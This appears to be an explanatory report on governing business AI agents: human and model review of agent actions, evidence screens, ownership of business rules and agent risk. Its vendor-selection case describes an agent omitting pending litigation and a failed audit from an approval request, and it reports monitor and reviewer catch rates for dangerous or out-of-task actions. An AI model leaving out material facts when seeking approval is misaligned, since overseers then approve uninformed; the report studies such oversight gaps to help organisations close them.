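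A better display may not solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### The vendor selection

An attentive reviewer can also fail because the request leaves out important facts. In a hypothetical case from Forrester, an agent needs a procurement manager's approval for its choice of vendor. It reports that the vendor has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company. It omits pending litigation and a quality audit the vendor failed last quarter. The manager approves the choice, a reasonable decision given the information in the request.

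The company's log would show that the agent asked the right person, who approved before anyone signed a contract. The approval followed procedure, but it was uninformed because the manager never got to weigh the lawsuit or the audit. Rereading the request would not have helped, since everything in it may be true.

The result for the manager is the same whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. The agent may have looked up prices and delivery times because the task mentioned them, and never opened the audit file.

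A reviewing model that sees only the agent's request would probably approve it too. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* includes a related test in which agents received general company rules but not the facts needed to apply them. In the test's risky cases, human reviewers found violations in 122 of 300 runs, compared with 286 of 300 when the agents had neither the rules nor the facts. Those agents were doing the work rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer who lacks the same facts faces much the same problem.

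### Asking less often

If too many requests make people careless, a company could ask them to approve only consequential actions. Anthropic's planted-command study gives this some support, because the testers did better when they had seen fewer prompts. But even early in a session, they approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea more directly by having 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. One group approved every action. For a second group, a reviewing model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks.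 A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model selects | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approvals when asked about an out-of-task action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions that came back to them. (This group did not see every such action, so its rate isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

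Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but a traveller might well want. Without that action, the approval rates in the first two groups fall to about 32 and 40 per cent. The participants also acted as the assistant's user, who has the authority to extend its task, whereas a clerk who approves a contract renewal may not. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause the fatigue that fewer prompts should prevent, so the study is stronger evidence that selection is insufficient than that it is useless.

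The content of each prompt can also help reviewers tell serious actions from trivial ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since a familiar service name is not enough.

### Evidence from an independent source

The procurement manager needed facts that the agent had not selected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that gives reviewers such evidence. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are approved, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

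Separate software records the agent's calls and tracks which data went into each file, without using the agent's account. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions about requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Wrong requests approved | Right requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
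| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, may also have helped, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. Reviewers still approved about a quarter of the wrong requests and refused more of the right ones than they had with the short description.

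The experiment didn't compare the recorded evidence with a similarly detailed account by the agent, so it offers stronger support for showing reviewers more evidence than for using a source independent of the agent. The case for an independent source is mainly logical, since an agent can't leave facts out of evidence it doesn't supply.

The independent source can be wrong too. In a separate test, the tracking software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and marked the other 6 as having too little evidence to decide. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When its records were incomplete, it caught 64 per cent of the violations that depended on several steps, compared with 86 per cent with complete records.

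This software would not solve Forrester's case by itself, because it tracks what the agent did and would have no trace of the failed audit if the agent never opened it. The company could instead fill the approval form's litigation and audit fields directly from the legal and quality departments' records. If a record is unavailable, the form should show that, since the manager might take an empty field to mean there is no problem.

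### Auditing the approvals

A company can also check its reviewers' decisions by examining a sample of past approvals. It makes more sense to concentrate on large payments, new vendors, and approvals made within two seconds than to sample at random, because a random sample will probably miss rare errors. If 1 approval in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a wrong one.

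The auditor also needs records from outside the request. If they reread the vendor recommendation without the missing quality report, the approval will look fine again.

A company could also test its reviewers with planted requests, such as fake invoices that its payment system will never pay. Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can measure how often people catch a dangerous action, but not that measuring reviewers improves them. Li, Dai and colleagues offer a little support for that, because more than 90 per cent of the participants who recognised the risk in their scenarios said the experience had made them more cautious. However, what people say about their future caution is weak evidence of how they will handle a request after reviewing dozens of others that afternoon.

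### Choosing between a model and a person

Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143 of them. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The model's catch rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike most bad business decisions, and the study gives no false-alarm rate for the model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

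A person may know things that no system has recorded, such as a phone call in which the vendor agreed to a new price. A manager can also authorise a new commitment, whereas a reviewing model can only judge whether someone already has. But human review takes time. At the 16 seconds each that reviewers took with the short description, 10,000 approvals would take about 45 hours. Checking the 108 alerts from the earlier example with the best screen, at 33 seconds each, would take about an hour.

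A company might therefore let the model flag actions for an employee to approve or refuse. At the error rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen, the employee would stop about 6 of the 8 wrong actions the model flagged and refuse about 14 of the 100 right ones. At the catch rate from Anthropic's study, the employee would stop only 1 of the 8. The true figure could fall outside this range, because people may grow less careful when most alerts are false. In either case, the two wrong actions the model missed would go ahead.

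Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step a larger control system can use. They argue that approval alone doesn't scale, may come after a violation, and can be manipulated through a series of harmless-looking steps. A policy engine can determine when approval is needed and reliably hold the action until someone answers, though the answer may be wrong.

This is why OpenAI advises against relying on a reviewing model alone where an effect must not occur automatically. If a reviewing model misses 17 per cent of wrong actions, there is about an 84 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent wrong actions will get through. The payment service should therefore enforce a ban on paying new vendors without a manager's approval. The reviewing model can still help by flagging an odd invoice to the manager, and a spending limit in the payment service would cap the loss if both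 the model and the manager were wrong.

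## Who writes and maintains the business rules an agent follows?

A spending limit stops a bad payment only if someone has set it at the right amount, and a reviewing model can only apply the policy it receives. Someone has to write these rules, update them and notice when they are wrong. Several teams usually share this work because an agent's rules are kept in several places.

Suppose the furniture retailer has a second agent, which handles refunds. The retailer refunds customers whose furniture arrives damaged if they report the damage within 14 days of delivery. A manager must approve any refund above 500 euros.

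### Where the rules sit

The table lists the places where parts of this policy might sit. The teams are typical, but companies organise the work differently.

| Place | What it might contain | Who can usually change it | Who knows whether it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Refund damage reported within 14 days" | Product team | Head of customer service |
| Tool description | "Use this tool to refund customers for damaged goods" | Developers | Head of customer service |
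| Retrieved documents | The returns policy on the staff website | Whoever edits the website | Customer service and legal |
| Code | A calculation of the days since delivery | Developers | Customer service, if someone explains the calculation |
| Permissions | The agent may issue refunds but not change prices | IT or security | Head of customer service |
| Limits in other systems | The payment service holds refunds above 500 euros | Finance systems team or a software vendor | Finance |
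| The model's defaults | Whether to believe a customer who sends no photo | Model provider | Customer service, by examining the results |

Security staff may control the permissions, but they aren't listed in the last column. Even choosing the right permissions depends on what the refund job requires, which customer service knows best.

The model's defaults can act as business rules, but they are easy to overlook because nobody at the retailer wrote them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, gives an example. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning suggests that it sometimes considered these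 details relevant, or presumed it had to include everything it had received.

When an agent follows retrieved documents, someone can change what it does without knowing it exists. For example, an employee who edits the returns policy on the staff website may think that only colleagues read it. Outdated documents are also a problem. Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, found during development that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. The company added details such as version and expiry date to the documents so that software, rather than the agent, could select the current ones.

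Copies of a rule can also diverge. If the retailer extends the limit to 30 days for Christmas but updates only the website, the agent receives one limit from the document and another from its prompt, and might follow either. If the code still checks for 14 days, the agent could promise a refund that the refund tool then rejects.

Moving a business rule from a prompt into code makes it easier to enforce, and IMDA recommends fixed controls rather than prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. But the rule's owner often finds code harder to check. The head of customer service, for example, can read a prompt and spot a mistake in it, but probably can't do the same with code.

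### An older problem in web applications

Security teams dealt with wrong business rules in web applications long before companies had agents. *Testing for business logic*, part of the web application testing guide from the security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a three-step login process. If a user goes straight from step 1 to step 3, the application might refuse, crash or let them in.

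Online shops have similar flaws. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders above 100 euros. A customer fills the basket, applies the discount and then removes half the items. Every request is valid and the software works as built, but its developers never considered what should happen to the discount after items are removed.

A vulnerability scanner cannot detect this type of flaw, according to Y-Security's *Introduction to Business Logic* (2023), which reproduces a later edition of the OWASP guide. Scanners look for technical faults that many applications share, and the discount has no such fault. PortSwigger's *Business logic vulnerabilities* explains that finding these flaws often requires understanding the business. They often arise because the application's designers made wrong assumptions about how others would use it. Current AI models can read an application's code and documentation,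 so they may well find flaws that older scanners miss, but they would still need to know what the shop wanted to happen to the discount.

The designers of an agent's tools make assumptions about the agent in the same way. A developer might assume that the refund agent will always look up an order before refunding it, and build a refund tool that doesn't check.

Security staff can help test whether an agent follows its business rules. OWASP relies on penetration testers, who are security specialists, to find logic flaws through skill and creativity. If the retailer tells them about the 14-day rule, they can try to make the agent break it. But they can't tell whether 14 days is the right limit, or whether customer service makes exceptions for customers who were in hospital. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes how this affects investigations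 of odd agent behavior, when the security team may not know whether the agent is misbehaving or acting "exactly as someone configured it".

### Certifying a rule and enforcing it

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model of data integrity that separates these two jobs. They argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need to keep secrets, while businesses also needed to keep their records correct. That October, 38 specialists met to examine the model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) presents the results and summarizes the model's rules.

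Clark and Wilson call a company's trusted records "constrained data items". For the retailer, these would include its orders and its record of refunds. Nobody may change them except through approved programs, which the model calls "transformation procedures". The retailer's refund program might record a payment and reduce the amount still refundable on the order, in a single operation that either completes entirely or has no effect. A customer's email is an "unconstrained data item", which a program must either validate before using or reject.

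The model has four enforcement rules, which software can apply every time:

- Users can change trusted data only through the approved programs.
- Users can run only the programs they have authorisation for.
- The system checks each user's identity.
- Only a security officer can change the authorisations.

An authorisation links a user, a program and the data it may be used on, for example:

(refund agent, issue refund, this year's orders)

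There are also five certification rules, which require someone to judge whether the system is right. That person has to establish that:

- the trusted data match the real world
- each program leaves valid data valid
- the system keeps certain duties separate
- a tamper-proof log covers every operation
- programs validate or reject outside input.

According to the workshop summary, certification is generally much harder than enforcement, so the model is designed to keep certification rules to a minimum. Software can easily confirm that the refund agent used the refund program, but only someone who knows the returns policy can certify that the program counts the 14 days correctly.

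Terminal 3, which sells data-privacy technology, uses an arrangement much like this for its own payroll agent. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential sets the employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This lets the person who knows the payroll set the limits directly. But the hardware would also enforce a wrong contribution rate, so someone still has to check the rate.

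In Clark and Wilson's model, an agent fits better as a user than as a program. A company can certify a program because it does the same thing each time it receives the same input, whereas an agent may act differently. The workshop summary contrasts programmed systems with people, who are "not particularly predictable", and an agent resembles people in this respect. The retailer can certify its refund program and let the agent use it, but that doesn't certify the agent's choice of which customers to refund.

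The model also includes separation of duties. In the workshop's example of a purchase, four different people submit the request, issue the purchase order, receive the goods and authorise the payment, so the others have a chance to catch a fraud or mistake by one of them. Giving one agent the tools for all four steps would remove this protection, even if each tool worked perfectly. Dividing the steps among four agents would restore only part of it if one team wrote all four prompts, because the same misunderstanding could affect every agent.

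The principle also applies to the people who build the system. Under the model, a programmer must not also use the program in live operation. For the retailer, this suggests that whoever writes the refund agent's instructions shouldn't be the only person who decides whether they are right.

### Singapore's division of duties

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June. It gives an example of how an organisation might divide the work among four groups:

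- **Key decision-makers** include board members, executives and department leaders. They set the goals and the approach to governance, and define "permitted operational use cases for agents, including limits on agent's data access".
- **Product teams** include product managers, designers and engineers. They define "the design and requirements for agents", test the agents before release and monitor them afterwards. They also teach users how to use the agents responsibly.
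- **Cybersecurity teams** define "baseline security guardrails and secure-by-design templates" for technical teams to apply. They also run simulated attacks and analyse threats.
- **Users** are responsible for "ethical and responsible usage", for training and following usage policies, and for "timely reporting of bugs or issues with agents".

This division is sensible, but no group is explicitly responsible for writing the refund rule or confirming that the agent applies it correctly. The head of customer service might be a decision-maker who approved the agent, or a user who reports its mistakes. IMDA expects product teams to translate "stakeholder needs or business goals" into a working agent, so the rule presumably comes from a stakeholder, but the list doesn't require that stakeholder to check how the team implemented it. The list also assigns building and testing to the same group, so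 a company that follows it would do well to have someone outside the product team accept the results.

PwC Singapore divides responsibility more specifically for a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a real business need and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on controls. PwC's AI Factory writes the prompts, chooses the models and manages updates. Subject specialists review each draft and can correct mistakes before anyone relies on it. When a refund agent pays customers without such a review, the retailer needs to find mistakes in the agent's rules earlier.

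### The refund agent, task by task

The table shows how the retailer, which is fictional, might assign the work and what each team might wrongly assume about the others.

| Task | Team | What the team might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Write the refund rule | Customer service | Developers will ask if anything is unclear |
| Encode the rule | Developers | The written rule covers every detail |
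| Test the agent | Product team | Customer service has checked how the rule works in practice |
| Grant access | IT security | The agent needs everything on the request form |
| Approve a change | Head of customer service | The tests would have caught any mistake |
| Watch the results | Finance and customer service | The other department would notice a problem |
| Stop the agent | IT security | Customer service will call if something is wrong |

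Suppose customer service writes the rule "refund damage reported within 14 days", and the developer counts the 14 days from the dispatch date in the order database. If a sofa took 16 days to arrive, the customer would lose the right to a refund before it was delivered.

The agent passes the product team's tests because they also count from dispatch. The product team believes customer service has checked the rule, including the date it counts from, and the head of customer service approves the agent because it passed the tests.

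The mistake could go unnoticed for months after launch. Finance, watching for overspending, would see refunds fall, which would look like good news. Customer service would receive complaints about refused refunds, but the agent's notes would record that the customers reported the damage too late.

The retailer could have caught this if the head of customer service had written some of the test cases, including the expected answers. One case might be an order dispatched on 1 March, delivered on 17 March and reported damaged on 18 March, with a refund as the expected answer. The agent would have refused the refund and failed the test. Writing twenty such cases takes an afternoon and requires no programming.

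The last row of the table doesn't show another gap. IT security can revoke the agent's credentials but has no reason to think the refunds are wrong, while customer service may know they are wrong but can't stop the agent. OpenAI recommends documenting who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before it resumes. For a refund agent, it also makes sense to give customer service a way to pause refunds.

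Confusion like this can continue after something goes wrong. In CIO's *Your AI agent deletes critical data* (2026), an executive at the data-security company Rubrik says blame usually passes among the business unit that wanted the agent, the engineer who gave it access and the security team that approved it. At Rubrik, the people who use an agent usually notice a problem first. For example, an agent that checks employees' time off once asked the executive to log an absence he had already cleared. Reports of such errors go to the IT help desk, which automatically notifies both the team that delivers the agents and the business owner, making it harder for either to assume the other is dealing with the problem.

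### Agents run by a supplier

OpenAI distinguishes between enterprise-managed and platform-managed agents. A company runs an enterprise-managed agent in its own infrastructure and controls the agent's credentials and access. A model provider processes the data the company sends and supplies the model's responses.

With a platform-managed agent, the supplier also runs the harness, so it often becomes responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action. If the supplier stores credentials for the agent, it must protect them, but the company is responsible for limiting the access it grants. Some agents combine the two arrangements. OpenAI points out that a connector the company runs remains the company's responsibility even when a supplier's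 agent sends it a request.

The retailer is therefore responsible for the refund rule whether it runs the harness itself or uses a supplier's agent. If it runs the harness, it can inspect everything the model receives. A supplier's agent may also follow instructions that the supplier wrote and keeps private. If one of these is to resolve complaints quickly, the retailer might find out only when refunds increase.

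IMDA advises buyers to ask suppliers what an agent can do and how it handles data. It also recommends evaluating features such as API keys with limited access, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. OpenAI suggests asking suppliers for past security audits. This information is useful, but the buyer has to take the supplier's word for much of it, and a security audit is unlikely to cover the retailer's returns policy.

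A buyer can verify more by testing the agent from outside. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether an internal system of agents kept information from people who shouldn't have it. Knovel used seven accounts across four business areas. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue, then ask less directly over several messages. Knovel compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

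The retailer could test a supplier's refund agent in a similar way, without access to the supplier's prompt or code. It could submit the same damage claim with different delivery dates, then compare the agent's decisions with the returns policy and its refunds with the payment records. The results apply only to the cases tested and may no longer hold after the supplier changes the model, so the retailer should repeat the tests regularly and require the supplier to announce changes.

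If a buyer can't verify enough about an agent, it can limit what the agent is allowed to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts an agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's system by default. A retailer with the same policy might let an agent in its customer-service software draft refund decisions but not access the payment service.

### Which changes reopen approval

An approval covers the agent as it was when someone tested it. IMDA recommends that companies define triggers for a new review, including updates to the model or tools, changes in the business or in regulations, and unusual or worsening performance.

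The depth of the review depends on the risk. IMDA says minor changes, such as "prompt refinements", can have a lighter review, and changes such as model updates may need a full one. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require reassessing the risks immediately.

Treating prompt edits as minor is risky when the prompt contains business rules. Changing "14 days" to "40 days" alters only two characters but could cost the retailer a lot of money. IMDA's category for critical changes might cover it, but only if someone recognises that the edit affects an important decision. An employee who sorts changes by type could easily send the edit for light review.

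OpenAI's checklist recommends reviewing agents when they gain new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. This is reasonable advice for security managers, but the retailer's edit changes none of those things, so it would not trigger a review.

What matters for approval is whether the change could alter the agent's decisions or what it can do. For the refund agent, that might lead to the following reviews:

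| Change | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, same rule | The agent greets customers more warmly | Rerun the tests |
| Prompt, new rule | The limit becomes 30 days | Head of customer service approves the rule and new test cases |
| Model | The provider replaces the model | Rerun the tests, and reopen approval if decisions change |
| Tool | An update lets the refund tool issue vouchers too | Block vouchers until customer service and security approve |
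| Data, new version | A new returns policy replaces the old one | Policy owner checks the other copies, then rerun the tests |
| Data, new access | The agent can read customers' past complaints | Customer service, security and legal approve |

OpenAI recommends blocking a connector's newly available actions until the appropriate owner has reviewed them, because an update may allow a connector that could only read data to change it.

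Tests are easy enough to rerun after every change. IMDA recommends running each test several times. Tests can still miss a change in behaviour if nobody thought to include the relevant case. Even the warmer greeting could make the agent more generous to customers who have no proof of damage, so it makes sense to watch the refund rate for a while after a seemingly harmless edit.

### Central rules or local ones

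A company could have one central team write the rules for all its agents, or let each business unit write its own.

One argument for central rules is consistency. IMDA notes that users tend to define safeguards differently in their prompts, while a company can apply a system-level control to everyone. Rules that are sensible on their own can also conflict. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Somebody with authority over both departments has to decide what customers should get.

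Central teams also help a company keep track of its agents. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that business units can build agents with low-code tools, which require little programming, without the security team knowing. It can then be unclear who approves changes to an agent's behaviour.

Rubrik's arrangement is largely centralized. A Rubrik executive says the company reached "a point of chaos" as it adopted more AI tools, each with its own terms. An AI Center of Excellence now coordinates the work. IT owns the standards for building agents, the security team assesses vulnerabilities, and legal sets limits on data handling and automated decisions. Business teams are "the consumers" of the technology. This should help with consistency, but the executive doesn't specify who would notice if a refund rule counted from the wrong date.

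Business units know their own work and can respond when it changes. Central review can also be too slow. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations apply a review process designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. A strict central process can therefore leave the central team knowing less about the company's agents than a looser one would.

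Several companies vary the amount of central review according to risk. MSD has five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an established impact assessment, and those at the highest levels go through a review of the company's systems and may need testing. The Brazilian bank Bradesco asks whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The answers together determine the project's risk level and controls. This gives business units a quick answer for simple projects. The MSD, Bradesco and Rubrik accounts do not report whether the companies' approaches led to fewer wrong decisions.

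Dayos, which sells software for automating business processes, applied similar reasoning to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and other easily reversed requests, about 60 per cent of the total, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. About 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

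In a reasonable split for the refund agent, central teams would set the limits that apply to every agent, such as who may authorise payments and where customer data may go. Customer service would own the 14-day rule and its test cases. Finance would set the 500-euro limit, because changing it affects the company's money as well as its customers.

Business units can also write rules without programming. The payments company Ant International is trialling a tool that lets employees describe in plain language what an agent should do. The tool turns this into a written procedure that subject experts, compliance officers and product managers can read and edit. Once the user confirms the procedure, the tool converts it into code.

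In Ant's example, a user asks whether any outgoing connections look like a particular type of cyberattack. The tool proposes a procedure that examines file names, file locations and the addresses being contacted, and revises it with the user. This could solve the problem of owners being unable to read their rules once they are in code. However, the code might not match the written procedure that the user approves. The tool adds checks to each workflow, such as having other models verify an answer, but IMDA's account gives no error rates. The example also comes from cybersecurity, where users are probably more comfortable with technical procedures than most customer-service managers are.

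IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. An employee who may refund up to 100 euros could then build an agent with the same limit, but not one that refunds 500. This rule doesn't limit how many refunds the agent makes, so the retailer would also need to cap the daily total.

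## How do organisations assign ownership of agent risk?

The furniture retailer has a risk owner for its agent only if one person knew beforehand that they would have to answer for the agent's results. If the agent wrongly refuses 300 refunds because it counts the 14 days from the dispatch date, that person has to decide whether to switch it off, find the money to repay the customers, and explain the mistake to the board. The head of customer service could write the refund rule, supply test cases and approve every change without agreeing to take on that responsibility.

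An agent's owner needs the authority to stop it, because otherwise the agent will keep refusing refunds until IT gets to the request. The owner also needs access to the agent's records to tell how many customers it has harmed, and a budget to pay for the repair without having to persuade someone else to fund it.

### Six possible owners

Most candidates for the job start with only part of this authority. The table shows what each would typically have or need.

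| Owner | Budget | Power to stop the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process owner | Needs money for testing and for compensating customers | Needs a way to pause the agent without waiting for IT | Needs records of runs that a non-programmer can read |
| Chief information or technology officer | Usually has one for the platform | Usually has it, except over agents that departments bought themselves | Has the logs, but needs complaints and results from the business |
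| Chief information security officer | Needs money for monitoring agents | Needs permission to stop an agent that decides badly, as well as one under attack | Has security logs, but needs the tasks and business rules |
| Chief AI officer | Needs a budget that doesn't depend on other departments | Needs authority over other departments' agents | Needs a complete list of agents |
| Committee | Needs authority to pay for repairs | Needs a member who can act between meetings | Needs reports from someone outside the agent's team |
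| Named sponsor | Needs a share of the department's budget | Needs a written right to pause the agent | Needs the logs and notice of every change |

The process owner can tell whether a refund is correct. Their department also benefits when the agent saves work, so it seems fair for the department to pay for the agent's mistakes. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which business teams own the results of each use and handle exceptions, platform teams provide identity, logging and rollback, and risk and compliance teams decide what triggers a review.

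The drawback is that a manager who benefits from an agent has a reason to accept too much risk. A head of customer service with a backlog of 2,000 claims may tolerate errors that finance would not. Departments may also adopt agents without telling anyone. More than two-thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's survey said business units bypass IT to adopt AI.

A chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer (CTO) runs the systems that agents work in and can often stop an agent quickly, so either is a natural owner for failures that affect many agents at once, such as a bad model update. But IBM's respondents expected their organisations to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, and no executive can know whether that many agents apply the right business rules. The CIO or CTO would have to delegate most of those judgements, and someone would still have to decide who makes them.

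Chief information security officers (CISOs) already monitor systems, investigate incidents and argue for limits that other departments dislike. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), from a research firm that advises security teams, describes them as emerging leaders of AI governance. However, security staff can recognise a stolen credential more easily than a refund that isn't due. Deloitte argues that it is increasingly unrealistic to expect any single function to own technology risk from end to end. A CISO also needs to know how much risk the company is willing to take, but only 31 per cent of CISOs in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) felt fully aligned with their executives and board on this.

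A chief AI officer has time for the subject and can settle disputes between departments. But a company may create the post mainly to get more departments using AI, and an officer whose bonus depends on launching agents has an incentive not to stop one. An officer without authority over customer service can't change how that department handles refunds.

A committee can bring legal, finance, security and the business into one decision, which suits questions such as how much money any agent may spend. But a committee that meets monthly can't stop an agent between meetings, and when ten people share a decision, each can deny responsibility for it. IBM tells companies to stop assuming that governance will scale through more reviews and committees alone. IBM has an interest in this advice because it sells software for governing AI, but a monthly meeting clearly can't review thousands of decisions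 a day.

Naming a sponsor for each agent gives everyone a person to contact. It also reveals agents that nobody will take responsibility for, which the company can then switch off. But anyone can enter a name in a form, so the sponsor might be a developer who set up the agent and has no say over the budget, or someone who has left the company.

A company can combine these arrangements, and most large ones probably have to. The head of customer service is probably the best owner for the refund agent, because its most likely serious failures are wrong refund decisions. The CIO would own the platform, the CISO could stop the agent in an emergency, and a committee would set limits for all the retailer's agents. For an agent that restarts servers, the CIO would own both the process and the platform.

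### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. In this model, the business owns the risk, risk and compliance functions challenge the business, and internal audit checks both.

At the retailer, customer service would be the first line for the refund agent. The head of customer service decides whether the agent is good enough to use and accepts the remaining risk. IT is also part of the first line to the extent that it runs the agent.

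A compliance officer in the second line might ask how customer service knows that the agent counts the 14 days from delivery. The officer can set a minimum standard for testing and raise an objection with senior management, but doesn't take over the risk or approve individual refunds.

Internal audit is the third line, and it reports to the board so that the managers it examines can't overrule it. An auditor might compare 50 refused claims with the delivery records. They would also check whether the compliance officer ever asked about the delivery date, and whether anyone answered.

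It is awkward for the CISO to own an agent's risk, because the security team would then be challenging its own boss's decisions. Many security teams already run controls such as monitoring while also writing policies for everyone else. If the CISO does own an agent, someone outside security should challenge it.

The model can also create false confidence. If all three lines rely on the product team's test report, all three will miss the dispatch-date mistake. An annual audit is also of limited use for an agent whose prompt changes every month. A small company may have no internal auditors, but it could ask a manager from another department to check a sample of decisions.

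### Who answers for an unintended action

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online about how organisations assign ownership of agent risk (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells software that controls agents' access to other systems, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

One question was who is responsible when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action.

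| Responsible party | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security or IT | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 25% |
| Business or product owners | 18% |
| Unsure | 15% |
| Several teams jointly | 9% |
| The user who started the task | 6% |

The three-point difference between the first two rows means little. Even a random sample of 228 people would have a margin of error of about six points, and this sample probably wasn't random. Respondents may also have understood "responsible" in different ways. For example, a security team may be responsible for stopping a faulty AI refund agent while customer service is responsible for repaying the customers. 18 per cent of respondents said their organisations used no agents, so some answers may describe what people expect to happen.

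Business owners come third in the survey, but the respondents were IT and security staff. They would know if their own team had to deal with an incident, but might not know if a business manager had formally accepted the risk.

Respondents also said who decides how agents log in and what they may access. Security was the main owner for 28 per cent, development or engineering for 21 per cent, IT for 19 per cent and identity teams for 9 per cent, while another 9 per cent reported no clear owner. Security, IT and identity teams therefore control access in 56 per cent of organisations, twice the share in which security or IT answers for a wrong action. Some companies evidently have one team control an agent's access and another answer for its actions. This can be reasonable, since a security team may have granted exactly the access that customer service requested, but the people who answer for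 the agent then can't change its access themselves.

Only 32 per cent of respondents said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary says the other 68 per cent "cannot clearly distinguish" them, but this is too strong because some of that group can do so fairly clearly. Organisations often use several methods to identify agents, including some that make the distinction harder. Among respondents, 43 per cent reported shared accounts and 31 per cent reported agents working under an employee's identity. If the retailer's log lists a wrong refund under a clerk's name, the investigation will start with the clerk.

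For high-impact or sensitive actions, 59 per cent of respondents reported using policy restrictions, 53 per cent human approval and 32 per cent checks while the agent is running. An option described as logging and later monitoring only was chosen by 39 per cent. When asked about revoking a misbehaving agent's access, 29 per cent were very confident that they could do it quickly, and 7 per cent had no clear way to do it.

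Aembit benefits from the findings about identity and access because its product is meant to solve the problems they describe. It has a less obvious stake in whether engineering or the business gets the blame.

### Why other surveys find different owners

Surveys of a single profession tend to find that its members are in charge. In Splunk's *The CISO Report*, 96 per cent of 650 CISOs said they oversee AI governance and risk, in a survey that Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) dates to July and August 2025. Yet in IBM's survey, two-thirds of the CIOs, CTOs and other technology executives said they are accountable for outcomes in systems they don't fully control.

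These results and the Alliance's 28 per cent can all be true, because a CISO can oversee the company's AI policy while a CIO answers to the board for its systems and a product manager takes the blame for one agent's mistake. The IBM question also sets a demanding standard, because few executives fully control any large system. A better sign of trouble is that 70 per cent said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track, so the CIO may be accountable for agents they have never heard of. Splunk reports that 78 per cent of security chiefs are also concerned about their own liability for security incidents.

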